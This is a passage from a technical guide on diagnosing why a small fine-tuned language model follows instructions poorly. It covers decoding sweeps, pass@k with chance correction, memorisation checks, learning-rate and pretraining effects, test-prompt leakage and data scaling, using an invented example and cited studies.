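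Greedy decoding helps only where the compliant token is already the most probable one. If a model assigns a 30% chance to ending its summary in time and 70% to adding another clause, sampling will sometimes produce a compliant summary that greedy decoding would always miss. Greedy decoding can also make a small model repeat the same sentence until it reaches the length cap.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and samples from those. This removes unlikely tokens that would make the text incoherent, but it can also remove a token needed to meet a constraint. Suppose that after the 28th word of a summary, the model gives a comma 92% probability and the end marker 8%. With *p* = 0.9, only the comma is kept, so the summary can't end there. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. A small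 *k* can also remove a needed token, and a large *k* can let in nonsense where only one token makes sense.

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In a common version, the program divides a positive score by the penalty. This can break JSON, which repeats the same quotation marks and colons. If a quotation mark has a score of 6.0 and a wrong token that has not yet appeared has 5.0, a penalty of 1.3 cuts the quotation mark's score to 4.6, below the wrong token's. Many programs also count the tokens in the prompt, so the penalty applies to a keyword that the user asked for. A developer may not know that the penalty is on, so the program's default settings are worth checking.

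### A small sweep

Six settings are enough to find a serious decoding fault:

- temperature 0, 0.7 and 1, with the other settings switched off
- temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9
- temperature 1 with top-k at 40
- temperature 0 with a repetition penalty of 1.1.

Each of the last three adds one restriction to a plain setting, so a change in the pass rate suggests that the restriction caused it. The developer should also record output length, parse failures and the share of responses that reach the cap, because two settings can have the same pass rate but fail in different ways.

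The sweep should run on separate development prompts, perhaps 200 of them, not the 500 test prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If six settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 2.2 points each, the best score would exceed the true one by about 2.8 points on average. The bias is smaller when all the settings are tested on the same prompts, because they then have much of their error in common, but it could easily be as large as the effect of a decoding setting. After choosing a setting, the developer runs only that one on the test prompts.

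In the invented example, greedy decoding raises the pass rate from 38% to 40%, or from 190 prompts to 200. If 40 prompts went from fail to pass and 30 went the other way, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points by the paired formula given earlier, so the gain may be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, it closes only 2 of the 17 points between this model and the released one, so bad luck in sampling is not the main problem.

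### How far format and settings can move a score

The best evidence for small models comes from Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*. Using greedy decoding, they gave 20 instruction-tuned models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same multiple-choice questions with options labelled by letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and told them to reply with only the label. The table gives the share of replies that were one of the permitted labels, whether or not the answer was correct, on the harder of their two question sets. The average for the seven models under 4 billion parameters is calculated from their figures.

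| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 models | 51.2% | 98.8% | 44.1% |
| The seven under 4 billion parameters | 43.7% | 98.9% | 38.9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 7.1% | 100.0% | 18.5% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 99.9% | 99.9% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 32.2% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

The small models were only slightly worse than the rest, and the differences between model families were much larger. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo almost always gave a letter when told to, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama did so less than a third of the time. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model complied almost perfectly when the labels were numbers, but a team that had tested only this model, and only with letters, might have blamed its size for its poor compliance.

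Part of the effect may come from the scoring, which required an exact match, so a reply such as "B. Kidney" would fail even though the choice is clear. But some models did use the wrong kind of label. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers in place of letters and Roman numerals, the number of models with more than 80% acceptable replies rose from 7 to 13. They tested 4-bit versions of the models, whose weights are rounded to save memory, and the rounding could also have affected compliance.

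Lim and Lim also found scores far below chance, which are a useful warning sign. On questions with four options, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model scored 64.4% when the options were labelled with numbers and 0.03% when they were labelled with letters. Guessing among the permitted letters would have scored about 25%, so the second score can't reflect a lack of knowledge. Lim and Lim confirmed this by deleting the text of the options and leaving only the labels, so that any permitted reply was a guess. Across 17 models, the average was 23.3% with numbers, close to chance, but 13.9% with letters. The invented developer can run a similar test by wording the same limit in several ways, such as "at most 30 words" and "no more than 30 words". If the pass rate changes a lot, the problem lies partly in which phrasings the training examples covered.

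Li and colleagues tested larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on benchmarks that did not test instruction following. They combined four prompt templates, three decoding settings and zero, three or five worked examples, then divided the variance in the scores among these choices and the choice of model (a later section explains the method). On a truthfulness benchmark, the choice of model accounted for 25.4% of the variance, and template, decoding and examples together accounted for 18.7%. On three other benchmarks, the choice of model accounted for 1.8% to 9.3%, and the other three choices together accounted for 22.2% to 34.7%.

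These shares depend on which models are compared and how the variance is divided. The three models were similar in size, so the choice of model could explain little of the variance. Including a 1-billion-parameter model would probably have raised that share. On the hate-speech benchmark, dividing the variance differently cut the settings' share from 26.6% to 7.7%. Interactions accounted for another 41% to 54% on each benchmark, partly because a setting that helped one model could hurt another. A single shared setting can therefore favour one model, so a fair comparison needs more than one setting.

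Li and colleagues also ran one 7-billion-parameter model through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. It scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7% on the truthfulness benchmark, a wider spread than the 17-point gap in the invented example. The packages presented the options and compared the answers differently, and each drew its own sample of questions. If the released model's 55% comes from its developers' report, the developer in the example has to test that model again with its own evaluation program before trying to explain the gap.

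In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) investigated why repeated runs of an unchanged system give different scores. They changed one suspected source of variation at a time, mostly with GPT-4.1 Nano, an OpenAI model accessed over the internet.

- **Temperature.** Scores varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7.
- **Prompts and parser.** Clearer prompts and better parsing raised the average score of all ten methods of prompting they tried. Plain questions gained most, going from 10.6% to 31.3%.
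- **Scoring of intermediate steps.** On a number puzzle, perfect scoring of partial solutions raised the average and reduced the spread.
- **Reasoning effort.** More effort used more tokens without a reliable gain in quality.

They conclude that fixes to prompts and parsers correct the average but don't make a system more consistent. Their intervals support the first claim better than the second, since the interval for plain questions widened from about 2 points to 6. None of their models has a stated size under 4 billion parameters, and the temperature result may be partly due to how a provider groups requests on its servers. Some of the methods also add randomness of their own. Developers who run a small model on their own hardware should get steadier results from greedy decoding, and can check this by running the 500 prompts twice.

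### Repeated sampling and pass@k

A single response to each prompt shows what the model did once. Sampling many responses shows whether a good one was among the things it could have written. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* responses meets the requirements. If the developer samples *n* responses to a prompt and *c* of them pass,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* responses that contain only failures. When fewer than *k* responses failed, no such group exists and pass@k is 1.

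Suppose the model writes 16 summaries of the notice and 2 of them keep to 30 words. For *k* = 4, there are C(16, 4) = 1,820 groups of four summaries, and C(14, 4) = 1,001 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 2/16)⁴ gives 0.41. It tends to be too low because it treats the estimated pass rate of 2 in 16 as exact. The developer then averages pass@k over the prompts, and can compute it for every *k* up to 16 from the same samples. Sampling needs a temperature above 0, since greedy decoding would produce 16 copies of one response.

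The invented model's pass@16 is 62%, meaning that at least one of its 16 responses met the requirements on 310 of the 500 prompts. With a single response per prompt, it met them on 190. For the other 120 or so prompts, the model can write a compliant response but gives more probability to others. Those failures are therefore less likely to come from a shortage of parameters than from something that shifts probabilities, such as fine-tuning or the reward model. Choosing perfectly among the 16 responses would raise the pass rate to 62%, and a later section covers whether a reward model can choose that well.

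The figure also shows how unevenly the failures are spread across prompts. If each attempt had a 38% chance of passing on every prompt, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed on 99.95% of prompts, but 190 prompts produced no success at all. These deserve separate analysis by type of requirement. The model may still be able to pass some of them, because a prompt it passes 10% of the time will produce no success in 16 attempts almost one time in five.

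A low pass@k may mean that the model is too small or that its training never made the right kind of response likely. It can also be misleading, because it applies to only one prompt format and one set of sampling settings, and the same model may score higher with another format. In the Qwen3 results, eight attempts with thinking off produced a correct answer to 32.2% of the mathematics problems. With thinking on, the same weights averaged 53.5% per attempt and reached 72.2% in eight.

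### Correcting for lucky passes

Repeated sampling also gives a model more chances to meet a requirement by accident. A response that ignores a 100-word limit may happen to be short. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing this way, at least one of 16 attempts will pass 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so a pass@16 of 62% on such prompts would not be evidence that the model can follow the instruction.

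The chance baseline described earlier, which comes from prompts without their requirements, therefore also needs 16 responses per prompt. The single-attempt baseline can't replace it, because a baseline of 10% could mean that one prompt in ten passes every time, which gives a pass@16 of 10%, or that every prompt passes one time in ten, which gives 81%.

Suppose the baseline pass@16 is 20%. A simple correction is

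(pass@k − baseline)/(1 − baseline),

which gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.80, or 53%. This estimates the share of prompts on which the model can meet the requirements for reasons other than luck. It assumes that accidents are equally common on prompts the model can and can't handle, which is only roughly true, so results for each type of requirement are more useful than the overall figure. An exact format such as JSON with two named fields has a baseline near zero and needs almost no correction. For a loose word limit, pass@16 may be too generous to use at all, and the developer can compare how many of the 16 responses pass with and without the requirement.

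Sampling sixteen responses per prompt also produces a larger number of degenerate ones that satisfy the checker, such as a bare list of the required keywords. A person or a judge model should read a sample of the passing responses from prompts where only one or two passed.

### Prompting the base model with worked examples

The remaining test gives the base model several requests with good responses, followed by a new request. Without these examples, the model may continue the request instead of answering it. If the base model then meets word limits that the fine-tuned model breaks, its size and pretraining were sufficient for that requirement, and the fault probably arose in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

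Lim and Lim compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. With three worked examples in the prompt and numbers as labels, tuning raised accuracy by 8.0 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.4 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter one, but lowered it by 9.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With letters as labels, tuning raised accuracy by 13.6 points for the same Llama and by 27.0 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. These accuracies depend on knowledge as well as compliance, but they show that a base model can sometimes match its tuned version once the prompt makes the format clear, and that the effect of tuning depends heavily on the format.

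If all the examples in the prompt have responses of about 30 words, the base model may copy that length and ignore the stated limit. Examples with limits of 20, 50 and 80 words, each with a response that fits, make this less likely when the new request asks for 30. The program should cut the output where the base model starts a new request, since that model has not learned to end its turn. The prompt also has to fit within the input limit, or the program may cut off the request. Results can depend on the choice of examples, so the developer should try several sets and give the fine-tuned model the same ones. If the examples help both models equally, the fine-tuned model may just have needed a clearer prompt.

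A failure by the base model is much less informative. A model that can't pick up a pattern from five examples in a prompt may still learn it from thousands during fine-tuning, so this result doesn't justify the cost of a larger model.

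## Testing the training budget

A small model may follow instructions poorly because fine-tuning stopped too early or used the wrong learning rate or batch size. The model may also have seen too little text in pretraining to learn much or, as some recent evidence suggests, so much that fine-tuning damages it. Before testing these explanations, the developer should check that the training program works.

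### Can the model memorise 100 examples?

The developer picks 100 training examples at random, trains the model on those alone for perhaps 50 epochs, and then gives it the same 100 prompts with greedy decoding. The model should reproduce nearly every response word for word. If the responses contain 20,000 tokens in total, a 1-billion-parameter model has 50,000 parameters for each token, so its size can't explain a failure.

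Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct tokens:

loss = −Σ mₜ ln pₜ ÷ Σ mₜ.

Here pₜ is the probability of the correct token at position *t*, and the mask mₜ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest. In SFT the mask normally selects only the response. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), including the prompt wastes part of the training signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them.

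The loss on the 100 examples should fall close to zero. The test uses greedy decoding because, even at a loss of 0.01 per token, the chance of sampling an 80-token response exactly is only e^(−0.8), or 45%. Two examples with the same prompt but different responses will keep the loss above zero, so the developer should remove duplicate prompts first.

| What happens | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The outputs don't change at all | An empty mask, frozen weights or a learning rate of almost zero |
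| The loss falls steadily but very slowly | A learning rate that is too low |
| The loss jumps around or becomes infinite | A learning rate that is too high |
| The loss is near zero but the outputs are wrong | Different prompt formats in training and testing, or the wrong checkpoint |
| The response is right but the text runs on | A mask that leaves out the end marker |

If the model fails the test, repeating it at three or four learning rates, each about three times the previous one, shows whether the cause is a bad learning rate or a bug. If the model memorises the examples at any of these rates, the program can train it.

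Verma reports that the chat template of the Qwen3.5 models lacks the markers that Hugging Face's training library uses to find the assistant's turns. When a developer tells the library to train only on those turns, it either reports an error or sets the whole mask, which determines which tokens count in training, to zero. If there is no error, the run continues and the loss curve can look plausible, but the model learns nothing useful. Verma recommends checking before training that the mask is as long as the text and that its sum is above zero, then printing one example to see which tokens count.

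Printing an example also catches a fault that the memorisation test misses. If the mask selects everything, the model will memorise the prompts along with the responses and still pass. Passing the test doesn't show that the settings are good for 20,000 examples, because the model can memorise 100 with almost any workable learning rate.

### More steps on the same data

Once the model passes, the developer can vary the number of steps while keeping the examples, batch size and highest learning rate fixed. Runs of 300, 600, 1,200 and 2,400 steps, with several seeds for each, would show whether the pass rate is still rising. At a batch size of 64, these runs cover the 20,000 examples 0.96, 1.92, 3.84 and 7.68 times.

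In the invented example, going from 600 to 2,400 steps raises the greedy pass rate from 40% to 41%. If each figure is an average over three seeds, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 × √(2/3) = 2.0 points, and the 95% interval for the change is about −3 to +5 points. So more steps at the current settings would close at most about a third of the 15-point gap that remains after switching to greedy decoding.

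This result is weaker evidence about the settings themselves. If the learning rate had been somewhat too low, training for four times as many steps would probably have produced a clear gain, but a rate that was too high could have harmed both runs equally.

### Why a halfway checkpoint is not a shorter run

Using the step-1,200 checkpoint of a 2,400-step run in place of a completed 1,200-step run usually gives the wrong answer, because most training programs lower the learning rate as they go. If the rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, it is still at half its peak at step 1,200 of the long run, but has reached zero by the end of the short one. Over those 1,200 steps, the rate has also averaged 75% of the peak in the long run, against 50% in the short one. The long run has therefore made larger updates to the weights by that point, without the small final updates that let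 them settle.

The final steps of pretraining, when the learning rate decays, can matter a good deal. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026), a 1-billion-parameter model that kept a constant rate finished pretraining with a held-out loss 0.071 higher than the best model whose rate decayed. A developer who compares a halfway checkpoint with the final one may therefore think the extra steps caused an improvement that came from the decay.

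The developer can avoid this by giving each run its own full schedule, which takes 4,500 steps in total for the four lengths above, or by keeping the learning rate constant after any warm-up. With a constant rate, the checkpoint at step 600 is exactly what a 600-step run with the same seed would have produced.

A constant learning rate may not reduce quality much. In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, a guide to fine-tuning small models, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) compared it with a rate that decayed along a cosine curve. On MMLU, the knowledge test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.4% with the constant rate and 52.5% with the decaying one. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, it scored 6.76 with the constant rate and 6.68 with the decaying one. But the constant-rate run reached its peak scores after more than twice as many examples as the run with decay, so a short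 constant-rate run might score worse than a short run with decay.

### Reading loss and pass rate together

At every checkpoint, the developer should measure the loss on the training examples, the loss on a few hundred similar examples kept out of training, and the pass rate on the development prompts.

| Training loss | Held-out loss | Pass rate | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | Rising | The run is too short |
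| Falling | Falling | Flat | The examples don't teach what the test measures, or the gain is lost in the noise |
| Falling | Rising | Rising | The model is getting better at the task but worse at predicting the exact wording of the held-out responses |
| Falling | Rising | Flat or falling | The model is overfitting: it memorises the examples without learning more that carries over |
| Almost flat | Almost flat | Flat | The learning rate is too low, or the program has a fault |

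Held-out loss can rise while instruction following improves, as in the third row, because a few tokens that become much less likely can raise the average loss. Suppose training lowers the probability of one token in every hundred held-out tokens from 10% to 0.01%. The average loss rises by ln(1,000)/100, or 0.07, even if the model's own summaries keep to the word limit more often. Ouyang and colleagues saw this pattern in InstructGPT. The held-out loss of their SFT models got worse after one epoch, but more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings. Stopping training as soon as held-out loss rises can therefore be too early for instruction following.

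If the second row applies, the developer should check which requirements the model still fails. A model can get steadily better at predicting friendly, well-organised answers without learning anything about word limits, because few of the tokens in its training examples depend on a word limit.

Training loss is a poor guide to benchmark performance when learning rates differ. Pareja and colleagues found that runs with higher training loss generally ended with better benchmark scores. These runs used lower learning rates, which fit the training examples less closely. The better runs also had smaller gradients (the signals that determine each update) at the start. Pareja and colleagues suggest using both signs to stop unpromising runs early. That may save compute within a sweep of sensible learning rates, but preferring higher loss would be a bad rule on its own, since a model that learns nothing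 also has a high training loss.

### Learning rate and batch size

The same guide has some of the most detailed evidence on these settings, although its models are larger than the invented model. Pareja and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with 3 or 7 billion parameters and used the 7-billion-parameter Granite model for their main results. They tried four learning rates while holding everything else constant.

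| Learning rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 6.76 | 38% |
| 0.00004 | 6.64 | 36% |
| 0.00008 | 6.53 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 6.47 | 30% |

MMLU stayed at 52% throughout, so a developer who tracked only this knowledge test would have seen no effect. The best learning rate for Granite was the lowest in this sweep, so an even lower one might have done better. The best rate for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was 0.000001, twenty times lower than Granite's, so copying a learning rate from one base model to another is risky. All of these are single runs, which Pareja and colleagues acknowledge may add noise.

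They also recommend much larger batches than most developers use. Their MT-Bench score rose from 6.41 with 128 examples per batch to 6.77 with 3,840 and 6.83 with 7,680. They say they ran each experiment for about the same number of steps, but the example counts they report for the best MMLU checkpoints imply about 16,400 steps at the smallest batch size and 1,160 at the largest. At those checkpoints, the largest-batch run had processed over four times as many examples as the smallest-batch run. They report that the small-batch runs levelled off earlier, so the extra examples may not explain the whole difference.

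This advice doesn't apply to the invented model. Pareja and colleagues had over 800,000 examples in their main dataset. With 20,000 examples, a batch size of 3,840 would give about five steps per epoch, so ten epochs would update the weights only 52 times. It makes more sense for this developer to compare batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128, and to state whether the number of steps or the number of epochs was held fixed.

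The larger share of the compute should go to testing the learning rate. A reasonable sweep tries the current rate, a third of it and three times it, all at 600 steps. If the best result is at either end, the sweep should go further in that direction. The developer can then repeat the 2,400-step run at the best rate, since a longer run may work better with a lower one. If the pass rate is still about 41%, neither the length of fine-tuning nor the learning rate is likely to be the main problem.

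A lower rate also tends to preserve more of what the base model could already do. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four base models with 1 billion parameters at a range of rates until they overfitted. Every model lost some general ability at every rate, but among checkpoints with the same training loss, those trained at higher rates scored worse on six tests of general ability. They therefore recommend the lowest rate that doesn't reduce performance on the fine-tuning task.

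### Too little pretraining, or too much

A common estimate from 2022 is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of pretraining compute, which comes to 20 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was trained on 100 times as many. By this standard, a released small model is therefore unlikely to have been trained on too little text, though one that a team pretrained on a tight budget may have been.

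If checkpoints from pretraining are available, the developer can fine-tune several of them on the same instruction data. A pass rate that is still rising at the last checkpoint suggests that more pretraining would help. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on public checkpoints of three models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* and found that a better base model does not always produce a better fine-tuned model.

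Springer and colleagues' clearest case was OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed only as well as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three fine-tuning runs. They did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

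The public checkpoints had the schedule problem described above, because each came from a different point in one decaying run. To remove it, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained on more text. Extra pretraining still helped at first, because the base model improved faster than the damage grew, but beyond some point the damage outgrew the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower rate could delay the decline, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

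In later work, Rofin and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the falling learning rate in pretraining rather than to the number of tokens. They argue that the falling rate leaves the model in a "sharp" region, where small changes to the weights cause large changes in its predictions. In two models with a long constant-rate phase, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. They say they can't claim causality because this evidence is largely correlational. They also did not measure how well the models followed instructions on new prompts.

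The small-model experiments of Springer and colleagues suggest that learning-rate decay isn't the whole explanation. Every run ended at a learning rate of zero, yet the longer runs were more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of decay from that of training length.

Yano and colleagues tested the learning-rate schedule directly. They pretrained models with and without decay, then fine-tuned each one at a wide range of learning rates. The table shows the difference in points between the constant-rate models and the best decayed model at each stage.

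| Model and pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The scores after fine-tuning are averages over instruction following, truthfulness and knowledge. The direction is consistent, but a gain of 0.3 points is small enough to be noise. Like the choice of schedule, weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) can also have delayed effects. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay during pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks at all three learning rates tested. The model that was best before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards.

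Overtraining is unlikely to explain much of a 15-point gap, since its reported effects on models of this size are a few points at most. The learning-rate sweep already partly tests for it, because an overtrained model should do better when fine-tuned at a lower learning rate. A more direct test would be to also fine-tune a pretraining checkpoint from before the learning rate decayed, with its own sweep, if the base model's developers have published one.

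### Near-identical models that fine-tune differently

Giles Thomas's experiments in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* (2026) show how hard it can be to explain a bad result by the length of fine-tuning. Thomas compared two of OpenAI's original GPT-2 models and 11 of his own, which he modelled on the smaller GPT-2. He fine-tuned each of the 13 on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and had GPT-5.4 score all the models' answers together, so that a lenient or strict judging session would affect them all.

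He expected that models with a lower loss on general text would follow instructions better after fine-tuning. This was roughly true, with some odd exceptions. The model with the fourth-lowest loss came last, with a score of 11.91, while a nearly identical model scored 18.65. The two had the same starting weights and training settings, but one was trained on a single graphics processor and the other on eight, which split each batch between them. The judge scored the same answers three times, and each model's score varied by less than 1.5 points, so inconsistent judging can't explain the gap.

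Thomas then suspected the number of epochs. His program stopped training when the loss on held-out examples rose from one epoch to the next. He repeated the fine-tuning and recorded the stopping points, which ranged from 2 to 7 epochs. He next gave every model 4 epochs, and then gave every model 7. The table shows the results for the twins and a second matched pair, with the number of epochs in brackets where the program chose it.

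| Model | First round | Repeat | 4 epochs for all | 7 epochs for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved recipe, one processor | 18.65 (5) | 16.97 (4) | 14.46 | 16.91 |
| Improved recipe, eight processors | 11.91 (4) | 10.40 (4) | 10.07 | 10.59 |
| Original recipe, one processor | 13.36 (5) | 13.61 (6) | 10.65 | 13.68 |
| Original recipe, eight processors | 17.10 (6) | 13.57 (4) | 12.55 | 14.82 |

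The number of epochs affected the scores. Ten of Thomas's 11 models scored higher with 7 epochs than with 4, by about 2 points on average across all 11, while both OpenAI models scored slightly lower. The judge scored each round separately, so these changes are less certain than the gaps within a round. But the puzzling ranking mostly stayed the same. The weaker twin was last or close to last in every round, and the gap between the twins never fell below 4 points, so unequal epochs can't explain the ranking.

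The second pair shows that a single run can mislead. The two models differed by 3.7 points in the first round, but the gap vanished when Thomas repeated the fine-tuning. The program also stopped one of the two models after 4 epochs instead of 6. If he had run only the first round, he would have had two puzzles to explain instead of one.

The gap between the twins appeared in four separate rounds of fine-tuning, so its source is probably in the pretrained weights. Each twin was pretrained only once, so the experiments can't show whether the gap came from the hardware setup or from bad luck. Thomas favours bad luck and suggests that pretraining can leave a model at a point from which fine-tuning has no good route to following instructions, although he calls this explanation incomplete. He didn't record the held-out loss during fine-tuning, which would have shown whether the weaker twin failed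 to learn from the examples or learned from them without improving on the test. Measuring the sharpness of both twins would also test his idea.

Thomas's models are much smaller than the invented model, and larger models may vary less. Even so, if a model has passed the memorisation test but gained little from more steps or a better learning rate, the developer can fine-tune a second base model of the same size on the same 20,000 examples. If the second model does much better, the cause lies in how the first was pretrained, and a larger model isn't the only remedy.

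## Testing the instruction data

Longer fine-tuning raised the invented model's pass rate only from 40% to 41%, so the next thing to check is its 20,000 training examples. There may be too few of them, their responses may be poor, or they may leave out some kinds of request. Each problem needs a different remedy. Buying 60,000 more examples wastes money if many of the existing responses break the word limits in their prompts, and correcting responses won't teach the model to write JSON if no example asks for it.

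### Searching for leaked test prompts

Before running any of these experiments, the developer should check whether any of the 500 test prompts also appear in the training data. The model may have memorised a response to a leaked prompt, so passing it is poor evidence that the model can follow a new instruction.

A common way to check whether test questions have leaked into the training data is to look for 13-grams, runs of 13 consecutive words, that occur in both. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found none in their mathematics and commonsense questions, but 175 of their 450 logic questions (39%) shared a run with the training data. The logic questions and some of the training examples came from the same pool, which the original script had not checked because the researchers had assumed it was used only for testing. Removing the leaked questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points,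 so the leak had also distorted comparisons between models.

The developer has to adapt this check for instruction prompts. Many are shorter than 13 words, so the developer has to compare those whole, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Stock phrases such as "return only a valid JSON object with the following fields" can produce matches that aren't leaks, so someone has to read the matches. Paraphrases and translations may produce no match. To find them, the developer can use an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and read the training example closest to each test prompt.

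Training data can leak into a test even when the two share no sentences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos translated some mathematics questions into Greek using a model from the same family as the one that wrote their training responses. Their base model scored 95.6% on questions translated by people and 90.7% on the machine-translated ones. Three fine-tuned models scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on the machine translations than on the human ones, apparently because they had adapted to that family's style of Greek. A developer who uses one model to write both the training responses and the test prompts runs the same risk. Testing on a hundred or so prompts written by people would help to expose the problem.

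### Adding examples at fixed epochs and at fixed steps

To test how the amount of data affects the model, the developer shuffles the 20,000 examples and trains on the first 1,250, the first 5,000 and then all of them. Each set contains the smaller ones, so a larger run differs only by the added examples. The developer reshuffles for each seed so that one unusually good set of 1,250 doesn't affect every result.

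When the number of examples changes, steps and epochs can't both stay fixed, so it is worth running the series once with fixed steps and once with fixed epochs. The pass rates in the table are invented.

| Examples | Steps at 1.92 epochs | Epochs at 600 steps | Pass rate at 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 38 | 30.7 | 34% |
| 5,000 | 150 | 7.7 | 37% |
| 20,000 | 600 | 1.92 | 40% |

With epochs fixed, the model sees every example equally often, but the smallest run updates the weights only 38 times. That may be too few to learn much from any data, so the pass rate could rise steeply with the number of examples even if the added ones contained nothing new.

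When every run trains for the same number of steps, the model sees each example 16 times as often in the 1,250-example run as in the 20,000-example run. If that much repetition makes the model overfit, the small run will score too low and extra data will look more valuable than it is. If the model needs repetition to learn, the large run will score too low instead.

Repeating a small set of examples can work better than training once on a larger set. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on nested subsets of long worked solutions and gave each run its own learning-rate schedule. Each of the main runs had 51,200 updates, with one example per update. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 8.4% on difficult mathematics and science questions after one pass over 51,200 examples, 29.1% after 8 passes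 over 6,400, and 12.4% after 128 passes over 400. They chose the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so a badly tuned rate is unlikely to explain its low score.

Part of the effect came from the model learning to end its responses. After one pass over the training data, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model finished 24% of its responses within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. This difference may matter less for short responses, such as a 30-word summary. Still, a developer who saw only the runs with one and eight passes might have concluded that more data was harmful, when the model needed more passes over the data.

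In the invented example, the run with 20,000 examples had the least repetition and still scored highest. Training on the same 20,000 for 7.7 epochs instead of 1.92 raised the pass rate only to 41%, so more repetition helps only a little. The 34% from 1,250 examples is less reliable, because 30.7 epochs may have been too many. A 150-step run on those examples would also take 7.7 epochs, and a score above 34% would show that the full 600 steps had caused overfitting.

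### How far to trust the line

The invented pass rate rises by 3 points each time the data quadruple:

pass rate = 40 + 3 × log₄(examples ÷ 20,000).

The formula predicts a pass rate of 43% for 80,000 examples. If each of the three measured pass rates is an average over three seeds, with the seed standard deviation of 2.5 points given earlier, the 95% interval is about 1 to 5 points for the gain per quadrupling and 39% to 47% for the prediction at 80,000. The prediction's interval also assumes that the gain per quadrupling stays constant up to 80,000 examples.

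The prediction also can't hold at 600 steps, because 600 steps cover only 38,400 examples, for which the formula gives 41.4%. Training on all 80,000 for the original 1.92 epochs takes 2,400 steps. The developer should then compare the result with the 41% that the original 20,000 examples reached in 2,400 steps, since the earlier 40% came from a shorter run.

Test prompts that leak into the training data can also make the score rise as examples are added. Suppose that 25 of the 500 test prompts each have one copy among the 20,000 examples. About six of those copies will fall in the 5,000-example subset. If the model passes every prompt it has trained on and would otherwise pass 37% of them, the leak adds 0.8 points to the score at 5,000 examples and 3.2 points at 20,000. The 2.4-point difference would account for most of the 3-point rise between the two sizes.

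In published experiments, such lines often flatten. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on between 10% and 100% of the data for one information-extraction task. Training on 25% gave most of the improvement. A single task probably needs less variety than general instruction following, so its line may flatten sooner. Kirouane and Petrocheilos likewise got a score of 69.5% with all 62,562 of their reasoning examples and 69.0% with a random quarter of them, but scores varied so much between seeds that the experiment could have missed a gain of several points from using the full set.

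More examples of the same kind may help a little, but they are not a practical way to close the 15-point gap with the released model. If each quadrupling of the data adds 3 points, closing the gap would take five quadruplings, or about 20 million examples. Even at 5 points per quadrupling, it would take 1.28 million. Both figures are impractical, so the developer doesn't need an exact slope.

### Whether a small dataset is enough

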